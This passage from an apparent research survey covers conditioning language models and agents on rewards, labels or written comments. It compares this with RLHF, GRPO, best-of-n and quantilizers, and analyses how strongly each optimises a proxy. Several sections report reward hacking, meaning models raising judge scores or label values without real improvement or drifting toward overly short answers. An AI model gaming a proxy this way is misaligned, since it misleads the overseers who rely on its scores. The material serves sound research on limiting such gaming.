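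Deleting low-scoring documents and training on the rest was again competitive with tagging, beating it on Python style and coming close elsewhere. But the model again learns nothing from what was deleted, such as the facts in a rude sentence. On two of the three tasks, the filtered model's output differed most from that of GPT-3, a much larger model that the researchers used as a rough standard of general ability. On the programming problems, however, filtering did better than tagging.

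Feedback also worked better when used from the start of training than when added late. The model trained on tagged text throughout produced 0.0013 items of personal information per character, compared with 0.0018 when feedback was added halfway through training and more when it was added near the end. None of the methods made a model safe against determined users. When another language model wrote prompts designed to draw out bad text, every model's scores were still getting worse after ten rounds.

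Each tag carries one bit, but the program that assigned it can score any text. The researchers used the same three programs to measure success. Their experiment therefore shows that conditioning is a good way to satisfy an automatic score, but it gives little evidence about whether conditioning can work without one. If the classifier misses a veiled insult, the insult gets a "good" tag, and the model learns it as an example of what users want.

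In *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023) had a model write replies to customers and compared each with a demonstration, the reply that the human agent had given. They labelled the model's reply 1 if a similarity score was above 0.6, and 0 otherwise. Conditioning on a 1, or fine-tuning only on the replies labelled 1, raised the average label by 1.5% to 5% on three datasets. The labels needed no human ratings, but using them assumes that the human agent's reply was good.

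Later work has used tags in other ways. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google tagged only a fraction of PaLM 2's pretraining text and still had good results on toxicity. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserts a warning marker at 5% of the positions in unsafe passages. When the model writes, the software steers away from continuations that are likely to produce the marker. This uses the model's own prediction of the label, so the user doesn't have to request anything. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) credits early work on tags with success but trains its own models on comparisons between outputs. Work on tagging continues, and *Steerable by Design* (2026) proposes conditional pretraining as a way to control language models robustly.

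### Asking for an answer that earns praise

Luo and colleagues replace the tag with a sentence or two of criticism or praise. They argue that a number discards too much information. "The response is redundant but correct" and "The response is compact but has many typos" might both be scored 0.8, although the answers have different faults. Scores are also hard to compare across tasks, since high scores are easier to get on simple maths problems than on difficult programming problems.

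Their feedback-conditional policy is a return-conditioned policy with a comment in place of the return. By the same rule as for returns, the ideal policy for a question x, an answer o and a comment c is

π(o | x, c) ∝ π₀(o | x) × P(c | x, o)

where ∝ means "is proportional to", π₀ is the original model and P(c | x, o) is how likely the reviewer is to write that comment about that answer.

The offline stage uses a fixed set of answers:

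1. The original model, Qwen2.5-7B, writes eight answers to each question.
2. The researchers drop questions where all eight are right or all eight are wrong, and keep one right and one wrong answer to each remaining question.
3. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, comments on each answer.
4. Qwen2.5-7B trains to predict the answer from the question and the comment. Good and bad answers count equally in the loss.

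In the online stage, the software draws a favourable comment from a pool and puts it in front of a new question, and the model writes four answers. GPT-5-nano then comments on each answer, and the model trains on each answer together with its new comment. If the model was asked for a "correct and clear" answer but wrote a muddled one, it learns that answer as an example of a muddled answer.

The main baseline is GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method for language models. It samples several answers to a question, scores them, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Luo and colleagues trained GRPO on the scores from 0 to 10 that GPT-5-nano wrote alongside its comments, so both methods used the same judge. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

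| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Five maths tests | Three general reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Cloning correct answers only | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Conditioning on comments, offline | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Cloning correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Conditioning on comments, offline then online | 38.7 | 47.8 |

The offline result repeats a pattern from robots and games, where a simple filter does as well as conditioning or slightly better. Practice added 9.9 of the 11.7 points gained on maths. After practice, the method performs about as well as GRPO. Its lead of 0.3 points in maths is too small to mean much, and GRPO scored higher on two of the five tests.

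The model responds to the comments. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, it got 68.5% right when asked for an answer that would earn the comment "Accurate and clear; concise and coherent reasoning; correct conclusion". When asked for an incoherent and unfocused answer, it got 17.1% right. The original model got 63.8%. It isn't surprising that the 46.7-point drop is much larger than the 4.7-point gain, because a model can give a wrong answer to any problem but a right one only if it is able to solve it. Asking for a comment that mentioned superfluous code raised the share of answers containing code from 23% to 74%.

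This is better control than many return-conditioned policies achieve with numbers. Luo and colleagues also gave the same comments to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the model trained to follow instructions. Its accuracy stayed between 76% and 78% whatever the comment, which they attribute to its training on verified good answers only.

In principle, comments have another advantage over numbers because a user could ask for a combination of qualities that no demonstrator achieved. A model trained on answers labeled "correct but long-winded" and "brief but wrong" might be able to produce one that is correct and brief. Luo and colleagues compare this with image generators, which can draw a banana surfing after learning from separate pictures of bananas and surfers. But when they tested whether comments can steer the model, they used comments from the training data, so their experiments don't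 show whether it can meet requests for new combinations.

### Judgements of quality outside the loss

Luo and colleagues write that their method works "without relying on verifiers, scalar conversion, or data filtering". This accurately describes the loss, which contains no quality score and treats praised and criticised answers alike. But the rest of the procedure includes several judgements of quality, some of them numerical.

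The first is the choice of offline data. Keeping one right and one wrong answer per question requires a way to tell which answers are right. This selection also makes conditioning easier, because it guarantees a difference between the answers for the comments to describe.

GPT-5-nano's comments also depend on the right answer, because its instructions include a reference answer for each question and require it to check whether the final result matches. A comment that begins "correct" is therefore much like an answer checker's output written as a sentence. The comment can also mention clarity and rigour, which an answer checker can't assess.

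The comments are less detailed than the case for written feedback would suggest. Under the instructions, the summary can contain only adjectives and adverbs, with no mention of where an answer goes wrong or how to improve it. This restriction makes sense if the comment is to serve as a target, because a user has to make the request before the answer exists and so can't ask for "no sign error in the third line". The comment has to describe a kind of answer, such as "clear and rigorous", and therefore loses the detail that makes a teacher's comments useful.

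Finally, someone has to choose which comments the model should aim for. The researchers point out that training doesn't require this choice, because the model learns from every comment. But practice and testing both use a pool of favourable comments, which the researchers selected using the 0-to-10 scores. This selection expresses the same preference that the user of any return-conditioned policy expresses by asking for a high return. Picking the favourable comments by reading them would also have required a judgement of quality.

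Avoiding a number in the loss is therefore different from avoiding a judgement of quality, and Luo and colleagues show only that the first is possible. In their experiment it didn't even save any labelling, since GPT-5-nano wrote the comment and the score in the same reply. (There is also a mathematical sense in which conditioning on praise implies a reward, namely the logarithm of the probability of being praised.)

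Comments could still save work outside the laboratory. Users already write "great, but too long" without being asked, and a designer who trains on such remarks doesn't have to decide how many points to deduct for length. Whoever writes the request makes that decision instead, as happened when a courier company labelled shifts separately for deliveries and close passes.

The nearest test of this used comments in the style of ordinary users, such as "That looks right to me, concise and easy to follow." Training on these rougher comments raised average maths accuracy from 27.0% to 32.8%, compared with 35.3% for reviewer-style comments under the same settings. But the simulated user was again GPT-5-nano, with the reference answer in its instructions. A real user who asks a maths question usually doesn't know the answer, and may praise a wrong answer that sounds confident. The researchers report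 no variant that removes both the reference answer and the scores, so the case that matters most to a designer with only user comments is still untested.

### Lower scores at the same accuracy

Luo and colleagues also claim that their method avoids reward hacking, in which a model raises a proxy score without improving what the designer wants. As evidence, they tracked the scores that GPT-5-nano gave to each model's answers during training. Scores rose sharply for both methods at first, and both reached their best accuracy within about 30 steps. After that, GRPO's scores stayed higher than the feedback-conditional policy's, although the two were about equally accurate.

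This suggests that conditioning puts less optimisation pressure on the score. GRPO rewards every increase in the score, while the feedback-conditional policy only has to produce answers that fit a favourable comment. An answer scoring 8 may fit such a comment as well as one scoring 10.

It is weaker evidence that GRPO was hacking the reward. If it had been, we would expect its accuracy to fall as its scores rose, but its final accuracy was 38.4%, almost the same as the other method's. The extra points may have come from answers that appealed to the judge without being better, or from real improvements in clarity or rigour, which the maths tests don't measure. Someone would have to read the answers to find out.

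The judge was also unusually hard to fool because it had the reference answer. Lower pressure should help most when the judge is easy to fool, so a fair test would use such a judge and then check both models' answers by a method that neither had trained on.

### Praise for brevity

The feedback-conditional policy also had a proxy problem. Some comments in the favourable pool praised answers for being concise. When Luo and colleagues included these comments in the online stage, answers got shorter during training and the loss became unstable. When they removed comments about length, answers grew steadily longer, as they do under GRPO. The researchers take this as support for the view that reliable maths depends on long reasoning.

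They suggest a feedback loop, in which short answers are praised as concise and training on them makes the next answers shorter. This can happen even if the reviewer's standards stay the same. As a simplified example, suppose half of a model's answers have 600 words and half have 400, and the reviewer calls 80% of the short ones and 40% of the long ones concise. By the formula above, a model asked for a concise answer writes a short one two-thirds of the time. If these answers become the data for the next round, the share of short answers rises again.

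| Round | Short answers | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50% | 500 |
| 1 | 67% | 467 |
| 2 | 80% | 440 |
| 3 | 89% | 422 |

Each round uses the same mild preference, and no step searches for the shortest answer. The effect builds up because the model's output in one round becomes the baseline distribution for the next. A real model can also write answers shorter than 400 words, so answers could keep getting shorter beyond that point.

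The researchers may have introduced the preference for brevity by accident. Their instructions ask GPT-5-nano to consider qualities such as correctness, rigour, completeness and clarity, and don't list brevity. But all three sample reviewer comments in the instructions mention length, calling one answer "too long and complicated", another too verbose and a third concise. A model that imitates the samples would often comment on length and would usually treat short as good.

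Most readers mean "correct, clear and concise" as sincere praise, but it became harmful here because a model that has to reason in writing needs the space. The researchers noticed the problem and decided not to count this kind of praise, much as designers correct a reward function when an agent exploits it. The fix was easier, though, because the label was in words. They could find and remove the comments about length, whereas nobody can tell how much of a score of 8 out of 10 was for brevity.

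### Comments as evidence about a mistake

In several methods from 2026, the model instead reads a written comment on something it has already produced and uses it to work out what to change. The comment can be as specific as "the error is in the third line" because nobody has to request it in advance.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, start from the problem that feedback is available in training but usually not when someone uses the model. In their first method, the model answers a question, a larger model criticises the answer, and the first model revises it. Training then makes the revised answer more or less likely as a first attempt, according to

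weight = (reward of the revised answer) − (average reward of first attempts)

If 20% of first attempts are right, a correct revision gets a weight of 0.8 and an incorrect one gets −0.2. In the second method, the model also learns to predict the criticism, which should teach it to detect its own mistakes.

On puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, a model trained with GRPO alone was right 37% of the time on its first attempt. The first method raised this to 80% and the second to 88%. Gains on MATH500 were smaller, from 52.6% to 54.8% with the first method and 56.7% with the second. Supplying the criticism during GRPO without either method didn't help on the puzzles, where first-attempt accuracy was 35%. The model had learned to use criticism, but this didn't improve its answers when it received none.

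Song and colleagues also replaced each criticism with a sentence that only stated whether the previous answer was correct. With this change, the first method's results were clearly worse. This is better evidence for the value of written feedback than Luo and colleagues' comparison with GRPO, because it changes only the content of the comment. But both methods still have a numerical reward in their training objective. The comments help the model earn that reward and don't replace it.

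Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, come closer to replacing it. Their method has no reward model and doesn't ask the model for a revision. In one of their examples, a user asks for a function that returns all numbers up to n, and the model's answer includes n itself. The feedback is "Don't include n." The software then has the same model reread its answer with the feedback in view, and calculates how likely it would now be to write each token. Training moves the original probabilities towards the new ones. For each possible token, the signal is

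log [ probability with the feedback / probability without it ]

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.8 to the token that wrongly extends the range, but only 0.1 after reading the feedback. The signal is log(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1, so training makes the token less likely. Tokens whose probability barely changes get a signal near zero. GRPO, by contrast, gives every token in an answer the same signal.

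On a set of 131 recent programming problems, this method reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. It also helped with problems so hard that the original model almost never solved them. An error message can be informative from the first attempt, whereas a pass-or-fail reward provides no information until the first success. With up to 2,750 attempts per problem, the method found a solution in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the original model.

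In these experiments, the test cases for each problem determined which programs failed and what the error message was, so somebody still had to specify what each program should do. The method also shows the model its own successful attempts where it has any. Training with error messages alone reached 39.9%, with successful attempts alone 42.6%, and with both 48.3%. Hübotter and colleagues leave open whether the method works for tasks that no test can check, such as most writing.

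Other researchers convert comments into the numbers that Luo and colleagues wanted to avoid. In *From Words to Rewards*, Urcelay and colleagues (2026) have a language model translate people's comments into labels for individual situations, then train a reward model on those labels. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) matches each phrase of a criticism to the words it refers to, so that training can correct those specific words. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) trains on both a reward and a comment from the same judge. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a teacher model comments only on attempts that fail an automatic check.

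This work supports using written feedback, but it weakens the case that such feedback can replace reward. The largest gains came from comments that explain mistakes, and Luo and colleagues had to leave such explanations out of their comments. Nearly all of these methods also use a reward or a test to decide whether an answer was good. A designer who has such a test gets more out of it by adding comments, but these results are less informative for a designer who has only comments.

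Models that learn from comments also depend on the comments being right. Hübotter and colleagues warn that a model may learn nothing from misleading feedback. In their survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) rank training methods by how much of the original comment they keep. Feedback-conditional policies are among those that keep the most, and the survey warns that a model trained this way may learn to follow criticism even when the criticism is wrong. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues expect the main difficulty to shift from producing feedback to verifying it, which requires someone who knows what a good answer looks like.

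## How strongly conditioning optimises a proxy

Even a careful reviewer will sometimes praise a bad answer, so it matters how strongly a method pushes behaviour towards praise. People who favour conditioning hope it pushes less strongly than reward maximisation does. Under idealised assumptions, we can calculate that conditioning does maximise a reward, but how strongly depends on how rare the requested label is in the recordings.

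### The reward implied by a label

Let π₀(τ) be the probability that a plain clone produces the trajectory τ, and let P(c | τ) be the probability that τ earns the label c. The Bayes' rule formula for a conditioned policy applies to whole trajectories as well as to single actions:

π(τ | c) = π₀(τ) × P(c | τ) / P(c)

where P(c) is the share of all trajectories that earn the label.

KL divergence, written KL(π ‖ π₀), is the usual measure of how far a policy π has moved from the baseline distribution π₀. It is the average of log [π(τ) / π₀(τ)] over the trajectories τ that π produces. A perfect clone of the baseline has a KL divergence of 0. If the baseline has ten equally likely trajectories, a policy that always repeats one of them has a KL divergence of log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

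Suppose we want a policy with a high average reward that stays close to the baseline, and we set the reward for each trajectory to log P(c | τ). Rearranging the formula above gives, for any policy π,

average of log P(c | τ) − KL(π ‖ π₀) = log P(c) − KL(π ‖ π(· | c))

The left side is the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the baseline. On the right, log P(c) is the same for every policy. The other term is never negative and is 0 only when π is the conditioned policy, so the conditioned policy maximises the reward minus the penalty.

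Luo and colleagues derive this result for written comments. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) proves a more general version for language models. If the reward is r and the KL penalty has weight β, the best policy is proportional to π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β). *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof for whole trajectories.

So conditioning involves a reward even when nobody wrote one. Unlike in reinforcement learning, the designer doesn't choose the scale of the reward or the weight of the penalty. The penalty weight is always 1, and the reward is a log probability, so it can't exceed 0.

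For example, suppose reviewers praise answer A 90% of the time and answer B 45% of the time. Conditioning on praise doubles the probability of A relative to B. If a reward model instead scores A at 9 and B at 4.5, reinforcement learning with a penalty weight of 1 multiplies the original ratio by about 90, and halving the weight raises that factor to about 8,100.

The formula is simplest when each trajectory always earns the same label. P(c | τ) is then 1 or 0, so the policy drops every trajectory with the wrong label and keeps the rest in their original proportions. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never swear but may otherwise behave as before. Among policies that always earn the label, the conditioned one has the smallest KL divergence from the baseline.

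### A limit on how much can change

Suppose the user asks for any label in the top fraction q of the recordings. Every trajectory that qualifies becomes 1/q times as likely, and every other trajectory gets a probability of 0. This has three consequences:

- no trajectory's probability grows by a factor of more than 1/q;
- the KL divergence from the baseline is log(1/q);
- for any cost that is never negative, the policy's average cost is at most 1/q times the baseline's average cost.

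The third follows from the first, because the average cost is the sum of each trajectory's probability times its cost. The designer doesn't need to know the cost, or even to have thought of it.

| Request | Largest growth in any probability | KL divergence (nats) | A harm in 1 of 1,000 recordings now occurs in at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 2 times | 0.69 | 1 run in 500 |
| Top 20% | 5 times | 1.61 | 1 run in 200 |
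| Top 10% | 10 times | 2.30 | 1 run in 100 |
| Top 1% | 100 times | 4.61 | 1 run in 10 |
| Top 0.1% | 1,000 times | 6.91 | every run |

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed this kind of agent, which she called a quantilizer, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer ranks the actions in some distribution, such as those a human might take, by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the results, including the limit on harm and a proof that no strategy with the same limit does better.

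The top fraction q is optimal because of how the cost limit constrains probabilities. If the designer knows nothing about the cost, it might fall entirely on one trajectory, so limiting every possible cost to 1/q times the baseline means letting no trajectory's probability grow by more than a factor of 1/q. Under that cap, the highest average score comes from giving the top-ranked trajectory as much probability as the cap allows, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which gives exactly the top fraction q.

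MIRI also uses the quantilizer to answer an objection to agents that accept any result above a threshold. Such an agent might reach its threshold by building another agent that maximises the score. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if people almost never do.

The guarantee depends on how good the baseline is, and it weakens quickly as q shrinks. Requesting the top one in a million allows about 20 bits of selection, enough to pick the best of a million strategies. The agent is then close to a maximiser limited to strategies the demonstrators might have used.

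Two further assumptions matter in practice. The first is that the trained network exactly models the conditional distribution. A real network blends recordings and may produce behaviour that no demonstrator showed, and the limit doesn't apply to that behaviour. The second is that actions determine outcomes, because a policy can't reproduce good luck by copying the actions that preceded it.

### The top fifth of the courier's shifts

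With q = 0.2, the courier robot copies the shifts labelled 8 and 9 equally often. It averages 6.0 true deliveries, the same as the top-20% filter and more than either a plain clone (4.4) or a robot that always copies the highest label (4.0).

The share of runs that copy the shift labelled 9, which had five misdelivered parcels, rises from 10% to 50%. This fivefold increase exactly reaches the limit because the app's error put the bad shift near the top.

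Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, turns the limit on cost into a guarantee about performance. Suppose the true value of a trajectory is its label minus some loss that the label misses. If the demonstrators' average loss is at most k, then

average true value ≥ average label − k/q

In the courier data, the app wrongly counts five parcels over ten shifts, so k is 0.5. For the top 20% of shifts, the average label is 8.5 and the guarantee is 8.5 − 0.5/0.2 = 6.0. For the top 10%, the average label is 9 and the guarantee is 9 − 0.5/0.1 = 4.0. The robot gets exactly the guaranteed value in both cases. The top 30% would also average 6.0, and the top half 5.6.

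A designer has to estimate k before using this formula to choose q. Checking a random sample of the recordings would be enough, since k is an average over all the demonstrators' behaviour.

The guarantee also assumes that the label overstates the true value, or understates it by no more than a known amount. Suppose a courier rings the bell and keeps the parcels dry on one shift in ten, and the extra time gives those shifts a low label. Requesting the top 20% of shifts by label would eliminate this behaviour completely. The factor of 1/q limits how much a hidden harm can grow, but it doesn't prevent the loss of a hidden benefit.

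Carey proves that if the hidden part of the value can be arbitrarily good but only moderately bad, either plain imitation or full optimisation gives the best guarantee, never a quantilizer in between. If the hidden part can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers, which were trained to imitate the top-scoring human demonstrations, on three tasks with deliberately misleading scores. In the first, a car between two hills earned points for being far to the right, although the aim was to reach the finish quickly. In the second, a simulated hopper earned points for leaning forward, although the aim was to stay up and travel. The third was a pinball game in which players can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as a fault.

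On all three tasks, agents trained to maximise the misleading score scored highly on it but performed badly on the true measure, where the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer that copied the top 1% of hopper demonstrations clearly beat plain imitation, but on the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was the only task where the guarantee applied, because the bumper trick could only subtract from the true value.

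Carey points out that a learned quantilizer only approximates an exact one. The top 10% of the 380 pinball recordings is just 38 games. Carey didn't test return conditioning, which beat filtering on small Atari datasets and might have helped here.

### Choosing the target

A user who wants a high label can ask for a fixed value, ask for one in the top few per cent, or sample the requested label with exponentially more weight on higher values. The same trained network can handle all three, but they differ in how strongly they optimise the label.

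When the policy is conditioned on a fixed value, the optimisation pressure depends on how rare that value is. One courier shift in ten has the label 8, so asking for 8 moves the policy 2.3 nats. The label 9 is equally rare, so asking for it moves the policy just as far, but it yields half as many true deliveries. If the recordings improve, a fixed target becomes more common and the pressure falls, whereas asking for the top 20% keeps the pressure the same.

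To get an exact quantilizer from a return-conditioned policy, the software has to draw a new target for each run from the labels in the top fraction q, in proportion to how often each occurs. In the courier example, the target would be 8 or 9 with equal probability. Users often set the target to the highest recorded label every time, which optimises the proxy more strongly.

Exponential weighting draws each target g with probability proportional to P(g) × exp(g/β) and conditions the policy on it. Kumar and colleagues derived this way of choosing targets. The resulting policy gives a trajectory τ with return g a probability proportional to π₀(τ) × exp(g/β), which is also the best policy for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β. So a designer can train a network by imitation alone and still make it maximise reward through the choice of targets.

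Exponential weighting has no built-in cap like 1/q. Suppose one recording in a million has a label 20 points above the others, which all have the same label. With β = 1, the policy copies that recording 99.8% of the time. A policy conditioned on the top 1% would copy it in only 1 run in 10,000. This difference could matter a great deal if the high label is a mistake.

### Guidance and labels on single actions

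Some systems increase the pressure after training with classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. The software runs the policy both with and without the label, and exaggerates the difference. As Amin and colleagues write it for their robot policy, the probability of an action a in a given situation becomes proportional to

π₀(a) × [π(a | c) / π₀(a)]ʷ

where w is the guidance weight. A weight of 1 gives ordinary conditioning. By Bayes' rule, the fraction is proportional to the probability that the action earns the label, so a weight of 5 multiplies the implied reward by 5. This has the same effect as cutting the KL penalty to a fifth.

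Suppose 1% of recorded actions are rough movements that always earn a positive label, and the other 99% earn a positive label half the time. Ordinary conditioning raises the share of rough movements to 2%. A guidance weight of 5 raises it to 24%, and a weight of 10 to 91%. Guidance can therefore far exceed the limit for ordinary conditioning with the same data and label.

Amin and colleagues warn that high guidance weights can push actions to the edge of the recorded data and make a robot aggressive. They used a weight of 1 by default and controlled the optimisation pressure through the advantage threshold instead. If each action always earned the same label and the network were perfect, guidance would change nothing, because the label's probability would be 1 or 0 for every action, and those values stay the same when raised to any positive power. A real network gives probabilities in between,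 which guidance exaggerates.

Labelling each action separately also increases the optimisation pressure. When 40% of actions count as positive, conditioning on a positive label can make an action up to 2.5 times as likely. Over ten independent choices, the probability of a particular sequence can grow by a factor of 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,500, which is comparable to conditioning on the top 0.01% of trajectories. The combined effect for a real robot is hard to estimate, since in some situations nearly every action may count as positive, and conditioning on the label then changes very little.

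Conditioning on a single return for the whole trajectory doesn't accumulate optimisation pressure in this way. At each step, the policy multiplies an action's usual probability by P(g | s, a) / P(g | s). When actions determine outcomes, each numerator equals the next step's denominator, so these terms cancel and the factors multiply to 1/P(g), however long the trajectory is. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, so a designer who labels single actions can't rely on the limit for whole trajectories.

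### The argument with RLHF

One argument for conditioning over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is that it should produce more varied answers, which is useful to someone who wants several different suggestions to choose from. RLHF trains a model to steer text towards outcomes that raters like, whereas conditioning trains it to reproduce the range of text that earned a given rating. With conditioning, a user can also limit how far the answers exploit raters by asking for a rating that people often achieve.

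Even people who find this persuasive have reasons for doubt. Learning to reproduce the whole range of behaviour at every rating is harder than learning one good behaviour, so performance may be worse. Variety also matters less for an agent acting in the world, because one good plan is enough. If designers later find a way to give models feedback about how to generalise, that method may suit RLHF better, because following such feedback can mean departing from the recorded behaviour.

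Korbak and colleagues' analysis suggests that much of the difference comes from the KL penalty. Without one, the optimal language model writes only the highest-scoring text, or texts if several tie. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Researchers have seen milder forms of this collapse in translation, summarisation and other tasks, where outputs became less fluent and more repetitive. With a KL penalty, the optimal model keeps some of the baseline's variety.

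Since RLHF usually includes such a penalty, comparing conditioning with unlimited reward maximisation is misleading. Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that RLHF succeeds by staying close to a target distribution, not by maximising reward. They point out that other methods that approach a target distribution also work well.

Conditioning and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can give different results even when they have the same target distribution. Conditioning fits the network to examples of the desired behaviour and penalises it heavily for leaving any of them out. Reinforcement learning scores the network's own outputs, so a network that can't represent the whole distribution may score well by covering only part of it. This difference could preserve some of conditioning's advantage in variety, but it doesn't make the label more accurate.

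### Other ways to limit the pressure

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the baseline and keeps the one with the highest score. An output can be chosen only if it is among the n draws, so its probability grows by at most a factor of n. Best-of-5 therefore has the same cap as a request for the top 20%. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) also gives an upper limit on the KL divergence from the baseline of log n − (n − 1)/n, or 0.81 nats for n = 5.

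The table applies several methods to the ten courier shifts. The exponential weighting uses β ≈ 0.8, which gives it the same KL divergence as the top 20%.

| How the robot chooses a shift to copy | KL divergence (nats) | Average label | True deliveries | Misdelivery shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 10% |
| Best of 5 random draws | 0.79 | 7.6 | 5.5 | 41% |
| Top 20% | 1.61 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 50% |
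| Exponential weighting | 1.61 | 8.7 | 4.9 | 75% |
| Always the shift labelled 9 | 2.30 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 100% |

At 1.61 nats, exponential weighting gets a higher average label than the top 20%, because no policy with the same KL divergence has a higher one. But it makes fewer true deliveries, because it puts more weight on the top shift. Which method makes more true deliveries depends on where the labels are wrong. If the five misdelivered parcels had instead been in the shift labelled 8, exponential weighting would average 7.6 true deliveries and the top 20% would still average 6.0.

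Wahi makes the same point more generally. If the proxy's error lies within a range of width M, moving the policy by K nats can change the average error by at most M × √(K/2). Within that limit, the change depends on how much the new policy favours the errors, so a larger move can do less harm than a smaller one. In one of Wahi's examples, a policy that moves 0.28 nats reduces the proxy's average error, while one that moves 0.013 nats increases it.

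Wahi also works through an example with five possible outputs, in which the proxy overrates two rare outputs and the baseline has an average true reward of 0.31. As optimisation pressure increases, true reward rises to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40 under reward maximisation with a KL penalty. Under best-of-n, it rises to 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10.

The top-fraction rule follows the same pattern on these numbers. Requesting the top 20% gives a true reward of 0.79, but requesting the top 4% gives 0.36 and the top 0.5% gives 0.10. The top 20% has a KL divergence of 1.61 nats, at which the other two methods give about 0.63. This advantage depends on the cut-off falling just below the best output. At 1.1 nats, all three methods give between 0.66 and 0.68.

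In Wahi's second case, the baseline produces a worthless output half the time, and the proxy overrates it. Requesting the top half by proxy score then yields only that output, and the true reward falls to 0. The limit still holds, because the output has only become twice as likely, but the limit gives little protection against a fault that is already common.

Reward maximisers can also have guarantees. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a known correlation r under the baseline. For any policy that does nothing the baseline never does, they prove that

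gain in true reward ≥ r × p − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²)

Here p is the gain in the proxy, and both gains are in standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence, χ², also measures distance from the baseline, but gives more weight than KL divergence to large increases in probability. Liu and colleagues train an agent to maximise this lower bound, so the agent gives up some proxy reward to stay closer to the baseline.

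The bound also applies to conditioning, where χ² is 1/q − 1 for the top fraction q. The courier's labels have a correlation of 0.71 with true deliveries. If we treat each shift as a single choice, the bound guarantees at least 5.1 deliveries for the top 20%, compared with the actual 6.0. For the top label, it guarantees at least 4.0, which is exactly what the robot gets. A designer could in principle use such a bound to choose q, but estimating the correlation requires true scores for some of the recordings.

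### Measurements of over-optimisation

Most measurements come from language models, where a large reward model can stand in for human judgement. Researchers train a smaller reward model on the large one's preferences, optimise a policy against the smaller one, and check the results with the larger. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes the main earlier finding, by Leo Gao and others in 2023. As the KL divergence K increased, the true reward first rose roughly in proportion to √K and then declined.

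Aouad and colleagues asked how far a policy should move given how much preference data the proxy was trained on. In their theoretical model, true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the training data contain M comparisons between pairs of answers. The gain in true reward over the baseline is at most

σ × √(2 × min[K, log(1 + 2pM)])

where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K is larger than the logarithm, a further increase doesn't raise the bound. This holds for any policy that learns about the rewards only from those comparisons, so conditioning is no exception.

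For the top 20%, K is 1.61 and the bound is 1.8σ. Even with perfect labels, taking the top 20% of a normal distribution gains only 1.4σ. The KL divergence of the top fraction q is log(1/q), so in this model it makes little sense to ask for a fraction much smaller than 1 over the number of relevant comparisons. Ten times as much data would justify making q about ten times smaller.

To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. They then used best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers per prompt, or about 8 nats. For the smallest proxy, the predicted square root of log M explained 99% of the variation in the highest true reward that best-of-n reached. The pattern was much the same for larger proxies, and randomly reversing about a third of the labels made the fit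 only slightly worse.

Repeating the tests with exponential weighting, which approximates the best policy under a KL penalty, gave nearly the same relationship. This suggests the amount of preference data limits both methods in a similar way. But the tests reweighted answers from the baseline instead of training a new policy, and no humans judged the results.

Early stopping, which ends training once the policy reaches a chosen KL divergence, seems to work about as well as an explicit penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites a study in which a penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but not the true reward. It also notes that PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, already limits how far the policy moves at each training step.

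Another way to limit the harm is to make the proxy more cautious. Best-of-n is easy to exploit when the reward model is accurate only on typical answers, so *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers each answer's score by a penalty that is small for typical answers and large for unusual ones. Like conditioning, this favours familiar behaviour, but it does so through the score and leaves the model that generates the answers unchanged.

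None of these experiments includes a return-conditioned policy, so they don't show how one compares with the other methods at the same KL divergence. Luo and colleagues' comparison with GRPO comes closer to doing this, but it relies only on the judge's scores and the models' accuracy. A direct test would train a conditioned policy and a KL-penalised one on the same labels, bring them to the same KL divergence, and have people judge the outputs without knowing which policy produced them.

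## High labels that come from error, luck or misled raters

Even a network that models the recordings perfectly can reproduce the wrong behaviour, because a high label doesn't always mean the trajectory was good. The label may contain a random error, the demonstrator may have been lucky, or the rater may have believed something false. Errors and misled raters are also a problem for methods that maximise reward, but those methods usually handle luck better than conditioning does.

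### Random errors

Suppose each label is the sum of the trajectory's true value V and an error X, where V and X are independent and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The labels then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

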